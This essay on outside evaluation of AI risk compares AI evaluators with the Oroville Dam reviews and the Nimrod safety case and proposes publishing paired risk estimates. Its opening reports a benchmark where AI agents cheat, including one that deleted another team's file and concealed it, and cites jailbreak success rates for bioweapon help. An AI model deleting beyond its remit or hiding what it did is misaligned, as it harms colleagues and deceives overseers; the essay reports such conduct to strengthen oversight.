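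A Gray Swan test, described in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model works through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. METR avoided direct comparisons like these in May, but Gray Swan could publish them because it was testing released models and didn't need the developers' confidential information.

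The tracker also measures how often a single attempt to get help with a biological weapon succeeds. The rate was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 24 attempts on the first model and 11 on the second. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much harder to get through than others, and a developer may ban someone who keeps trying. Still, a low success rate per attempt doesn't establish that the residual risk is low.

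The tracker can't measure anything that happens only inside a company. It has no results for models that a developer keeps to itself, such as the one Anthropic decided not to release in August. Tests of the public version would not have revealed that Anthropic's biological-weapons filters weren't running on its contractors' traffic. The tracker also can't measure the developer's monitoring, its security against theft or the number of real attackers. An agent that behaves well in a simulated office may behave differently with real access.

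Gray Swan sells AI security, so it benefits when people worry about AI. The tracker also includes results for a version of one model that carries the name of a Gray Swan product, so the company apparently sometimes grades its own work. Because the test questions are private, that grading is harder to check. Gray Swan could reduce the problem by letting another laboratory re-run a random sample of its tests, as the engineering colleges re-ran tests in Gujarat.

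### Whether outsiders know enough

These blind spots support a more general objection, that an outsider knows too little to state a risk at all. It didn't train the model, hasn't read most of the logs, and may not know about the company's newest system. On this view, any figure it gives would be a guess, even though it would look like a measurement.

But how much an outsider knows depends largely on its access. METR says in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that its broad, deep access to the four companies let it bound the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. An evaluator can also show that a developer's evidence doesn't support the developer's conclusion before it has a good estimate of its own, as METR did with Anthropic's February argument about automated research.

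A developer knows more than an outside evaluator, but that doesn't always settle how much risk remains. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

An outside evaluator that is uncertain about a model's risk can still give a range. Suppose it puts the chance of a catastrophe between 0.01% and 5% a year, and a government accepts no more than 0.1%. The model may be within that limit, but nobody has yet established that it is, so the government can ask for more evidence before it allows the model to be used.

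An outsider's agreement can also be good evidence of safety, but only if the outsider might have disagreed. Suppose a developer is as quick to reassure as the levee builder in the second section, so that when it calls a model safe, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only from 20% to about 14%. Now add an evaluator that calls 90% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones safe, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the developer's. If the evaluator agrees, the chance falls to 5%, but if it only repeats what the developer told it, the chance stays at 14%. If the evaluator works only from the developer's written report, as METR did for the August section on misalignment, the chance would probably be somewhere in between.

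## Splitting the work of measuring, judging and publishing

An outsider who mostly repeats the builder's account can review a structure for decades without making anyone safer. This happened at California's Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States, where nine reviews by outside consultants didn't prevent an emergency in 2017.

### Nine reviews of Oroville Dam

The California Department of Water Resources owns the dam. When the lake gets too full, operators release water down the main spillway, a long concrete chute on the hillside. On 7 February 2017, water got through cracks and joints in the chute and lifted part of the slab, and the current tore away the weak rock underneath. Managers then limited the flow, partly to keep the power station from flooding, and the lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time. Only 1.6 feet of water ran over its concrete crest, and the dam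 itself held, but the hillside below the spillway eroded so fast that the authorities told some 188,000 people to leave.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) licenses hydroelectric dams. Since 1965 it has required owners to have independent consultants inspect their dams every five years, according to *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (FERC, 2022), its current rule for these inspections. After the Oroville spillway emergency, FERC asked a panel of engineers to examine its own programme. The panel found that eight inspections over nearly 45 years had left significant safety problems unaddressed (Hendron, Pinto and colleagues, *Assessment of Oroville Spillway Incident Causes and Recommendations to Improve Effectiveness*, 2018).

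The evidence was in the files. In 1962 geologists had described deep, irregular weathering in the rock, and a map from the construction period showed a wide band of weathered rock where the chute later broke. But the final geological report left out the detailed borehole logs, and it opened by describing the rock as hard and dense. The Independent Forensic Team (2018), which FERC ordered the owner to set up, traces how the mistake spread:

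- In 2005, after outside groups questioned the emergency spillway, the owner wrote that it stood on "bedrock that will not erode". Borehole logs attached to the same memo showed fairly deep weathering in places.
- In 2009 the owner cited that memo and assumed that water could wash away only three or four feet of soil. A table in the 2009 report listed up to 36.5 feet of soil and weathered rock.
- In 2014, during the ninth review, a panel accepted the owner's view and called the rock "very competent and resistant to erosion".

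The 2014 panel came closest to finding the problem. It considered nearly the same failure that happened three years later, but dismissed it because it expected the rock to hold and the lake not to escape. The panel may have been right about the lake, but by concentrating on failures that would release it, they passed over one that could still force 188,000 people to leave their homes.

Suppose each of nine reviewers has a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw. If all nine work from the original records and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all nine miss it is under 3%. If the first reads the records and the other eight rely on the first, that chance is 67%. The reviews at Oroville were closer to the second case. Each five-year review concentrated on what had changed since the last one, and the Independent Forensic Team found "cut and paste" descriptions repeated across reports.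 KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, quotes the team's leader, John France, as saying that no evaluation had ever gone back thoroughly through the files.

The spillway's record was also less reassuring than it looked. In 1969 engineers found the heavy flow from the drains under the chute "mystifying", but later inspectors came to see it as normal. Hendron and colleagues count only about ten uses of the spillway in 51 years, none of them near its full capacity. A chute with a 20% chance of failing in each use would have an 11% chance of surviving ten uses.

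### How FERC changed its inspections

Under the rules that took effect in April 2022, consultants still inspect every five years, but every second inspection is a "comprehensive assessment". FERC describes this as a "deep dive into every aspect of a project", including its design, its construction history and the ways it could fail. The consultants must also estimate the risk, at least roughly, and consider whether damage, a blockage or an operator's mistake could disable the spillway.

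Several changes are meant to stop consultants from copying earlier reports. They can no longer incorporate an earlier report by reference. If they agree with an old analysis, they have to explain why, and if nobody can find it, they must recommend a new one. They must also file a preliminary report at least 30 days before the inspection, which FERC can postpone if they haven't prepared properly.

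FERC changed less about who chooses the consultants. The owner still proposes them, but FERC now approves the whole team and can turn down a lead consultant whose work it has rejected in the past five years. Team members can't have worked for the owner in the previous two years and can't review their own earlier work. These rules are sensible, but a consultant who hopes to be on the next team still has a reason not to upset the owner.

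The new system is also slow. Owners have until the end of 2038 to complete their first comprehensive assessment, almost 22 years after the spillway broke. Hendron and colleagues had suggested a quicker check. Each year, a rotating board of experts would re-examine five to ten recently approved reports and question the owners about them. If consultants didn't know which reports the board would pick, they would have a reason to do all of them carefully. The surprise re-checks of pollution audits in Gujarat worked similarly.

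### The Nimrod safety case

A *safety case* is a document in which the operator of a dangerous system argues, with evidence, that the system is safe enough to use. Others can then test the argument. An AI developer's risk report is a similar document. The advantage of this method is that the operator must give reasons and can't rely on silence or a clean record. But it can produce a long document that nobody has properly tested.

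On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aerospace company BAE Systems and a team at the British Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, with the defence technology firm QinetiQ as independent adviser. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, reports that the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

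The government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. Haddon-Cave (2009), in *The Nimrod Review*, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. Fuel leaking onto hot pipes caused the fire, as Haddon-Cave (2017) explained in a speech, and the safety case had been the best chance to prevent it. But the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to support that conclusion.

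Having QinetiQ as an independent adviser made little difference, and Haddon-Cave held it partly responsible for the failure. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's finding that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions". The ministry's team also hadn't read BAE's reports carefully, according to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Haddon-Cave's inquiry used some staff on loan from the ministry, yet it named the people it blamed. A reader who judged QinetiQ and the inquiry only by their formal ties to the ministry might have trusted the wrong one.

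The review also criticised handing safety cases to outside consultants. Some of these consultants may never have seen the aircraft they were writing about, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents called "risk cases". Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists his six principles for them, including that they should be "home-grown". This is a good argument against taking the whole job away from the builder, because people who run a system learn about it by explaining its dangers themselves. An outsider can test their explanation afterwards.

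### What an independent reviewer can still get wrong

Neither failure seems to have come mainly from a conflict of interest. California's dam regulator is part of the department that owns Oroville, but the forensic team found no sign that the regulator had treated the department more leniently than other owners. The reviewers relied on other people's evidence, answered too narrow a question, deferred to people who knew the system better or assumed it was already safe. An AI evaluator could make all these mistakes even if it met every rule about who pays it.

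| Weakness | How it could appear in a review of an AI model | A rule that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed evidence | The reviewer reads the developer's report but not the logs and test results behind it | Work from the original records, and give reasons for agreeing with earlier findings |
| Narrow remit | The developer asks only about catastrophes, so the reviewer ignores smaller break-ins | Let the reviewer add dangers to the list |
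| Deference | The reviewer accepts the staff's opinion of what the model can do | Make the reviewer record its own estimate before it sees the developer's |
| Assumption of safety | Everyone takes several quiet months as proof | Ask how likely those quiet months would be if the model were dangerous |

### Two estimates, published together

The Oroville investigations show the value of having two accounts. The forensic team thought water pressure had lifted the slab, and that the slab was less likely to have sagged into a hole first. Hendron's panel thought it just as plausible that the failure began with sagging. Both blamed the weak rock under the chute and the reviewers who had overlooked it. Readers of both reports can see which findings the two groups reached separately and which are still in dispute.

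An AI developer and an outside evaluator could publish their estimates in the same way before an accident:

1. A regulator sets the questions. Each one names an event and a period, such as the chance that one of the company's agents will break into an outside computer system in the next six months.
2. The developer hands over its records, including a list of every test it has run, and files its own estimate with the regulator.
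3. The regulator picks an outsider at random from a pool and pays it from a common fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat. The outsider can add questions, and it files a second estimate before it sees the first.
4. The regulator publishes both estimates together on a date it fixed in advance. A note lists what each side withheld and why, and whether either estimate depends on it.
5. Each side can publish a reply, but neither can change or block the other's estimate.
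6. When the period ends, the regulator scores both estimates against what happened.

The developer still gathers most of the evidence, because nobody else can. But it no longer controls the only estimate, its wording or its publication date. The regulator doesn't estimate the risk, so a government that wants its AI industry to grow has fewer ways to soften the result. The government could still choose easy questions, so the outsider needs the right to add others.

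Developers could black out dangerous details and real trade secrets, but not the outsider's figure or the general reasons for it. The regulator would see the full text and settle disputes about cuts. If an outsider resigned or a developer cut off its access, the regulator would publish that too, so neither side could leave silently, as companies could in METR's pilot.

This would go well beyond current law, which doesn't make developers publish any probabilities.

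### Scoring the estimates

The usual way to score a probability is the *Brier score*, which a meteorologist, Glenn Brier, proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Suppose a forecaster believes that the true chance is q but reports p. The score the forecaster should expect is

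q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

This is lowest when p equals q, so someone who cares only about the score does best by being honest. Developers also care about many other things, including sales, but a public score gives them one reason to resist the lopsided penalties that push their estimates down.

For example, a developer and an outsider both estimate the chance of a break-in by an AI agent in each of ten separate six-month periods. The developer says 10% every time and the outsider says 40%.

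| Average Brier score | Break-ins in three of the ten periods | Break-ins in two of the ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, who said 10% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Outsider, who said 40% | 0.22 | 0.20 |

The outsider scores better if there are three break-ins but the developer does if there are only two, so ten questions are too few to tell who has better judgment. A regulator would need to ask many questions about many models before the scores could show that.

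Even a long record is of little use for very rare disasters. Suppose the developer puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.01% a year, the outsider puts it at 1%, and the outsider is right. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without a catastrophe, and the developer would then have the better score in every one of those years. If a catastrophe did happen, that year's scores would be 0.9998 for the developer and 0.9801 for the outsider. The gap would be tiny even though their estimates differed by a factor of 100, and it would appear too late to be useful.

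The regulator should therefore mostly score events that are common enough to count, such as successful jailbreaks or late alerts. Oroville had such events. Contractors repaired the chute in 2009, the repairs soon began to deteriorate, and workers patched the chute again in 2013. The panel in 2014 thought the chute was in good condition, perhaps because it mistook the new patches for the old ones. If the owner had recorded in 2009 how long it expected the repairs to last, the panel could have compared that forecast with the result.

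If a developer keeps underestimating minor incidents, readers have good reason to doubt its claims about catastrophes. But a good record of estimating minor incidents doesn't prove that someone can judge catastrophes, which may have different causes.

Scoring can also go wrong. A developer that never searches its logs will seem to have had no incidents, so someone else must be able to search them. An outsider who puts the chance of a break-in at 40% may score badly and look alarmist if the developer heeds the warning, fixes the flaw and no break-in follows. Regulators could reduce this problem by also scoring predictions about tests on the model as it was before the fix.

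### Money, time and secrets

Dam owners objected to the cost of FERC's new inspections, especially in Alaska, where a larger team means more travel to remote sites. FERC replied that one person can be enough for a simple dam and that its staff can waive some requirements. AI regulators could similarly limit the two-estimate system to the few leading developers. A $10 million annual review would cost even a company at California's $500 million threshold only 2% of its revenue.

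Finding enough experts would be harder. Dam owners raised this problem too, and FERC hopes that junior members of inspection teams will gain enough experience to lead later teams. AI evaluators could train people in the same way, but it would take years. Until then, the pool might contain only a handful of organisations, and picking one at random would achieve less than it did in Gujarat.

Delay is a serious objection, since Anthropic already had a more capable model by the time METR finished its review of the February report. An outsider with continuous access could work faster. If it didn't have time to narrow its estimate before a fixed deadline, it could publish a wide range, which would be more honest than a confident figure from a rushed review. Most releases don't need to wait for the second estimate, but a release should wait if either side thinks the risk may exceed a limit set in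 advance.

Secrecy is a stronger reason to withhold the evidence than to withhold a number. METR could still publish its conclusion about Anthropic in October, despite the redactions. But giving more people access creates more opportunities for leaks and theft. A small team working in the developer's offices, on the developer's computers, would reduce that risk but would be somewhat less independent.

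### Responsibility and the lower number

Involving more parties can leave each of them thinking another is responsible. At Oroville, the owner's confidence came partly from the many consultants and two regulators who had passed the spillway. Hendron and colleagues concluded that, apart from routine maintenance, the owner did only what its regulators told it to, and mistook compliance for safety. The Independent Forensic Team decided that it couldn't reasonably put most of the blame on any one person or organisation.

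The most serious objection is probably that a second estimate could become an excuse for the developer. FERC now requires owners of the more hazardous dams to name one person with primary responsibility for dam safety. The owner remains ultimately responsible even if that person is an outside consultant. An AI law could similarly require a named executive to sign both the developer's estimate and the decision to release the model. Under that law, the independent party would be responsible for careless work but not for the release, and its agreement with the estimate should not reduce the developer's liability.

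Readers may also pick the lower number. If the developer estimates the risk at 0.1% and the outsider estimates it at 2%, the company will advertise 0.1%, and a customer who wants the product will be glad to believe it. But a customer who gives the outsider a 10% chance of being right, and the developer a 90% chance, should put the risk at 0.29%, nearly three times the developer's figure. The law could require anyone who quotes one estimate in an advertisement to quote the other beside it. A regulator could announce that it will act on the higher figure until the two sides have explained the gap. This policy would give an alarmist outsider a lot of power, so the regulator should stop using outsiders whose estimates of ordinary incidents repeatedly turn out much too high.
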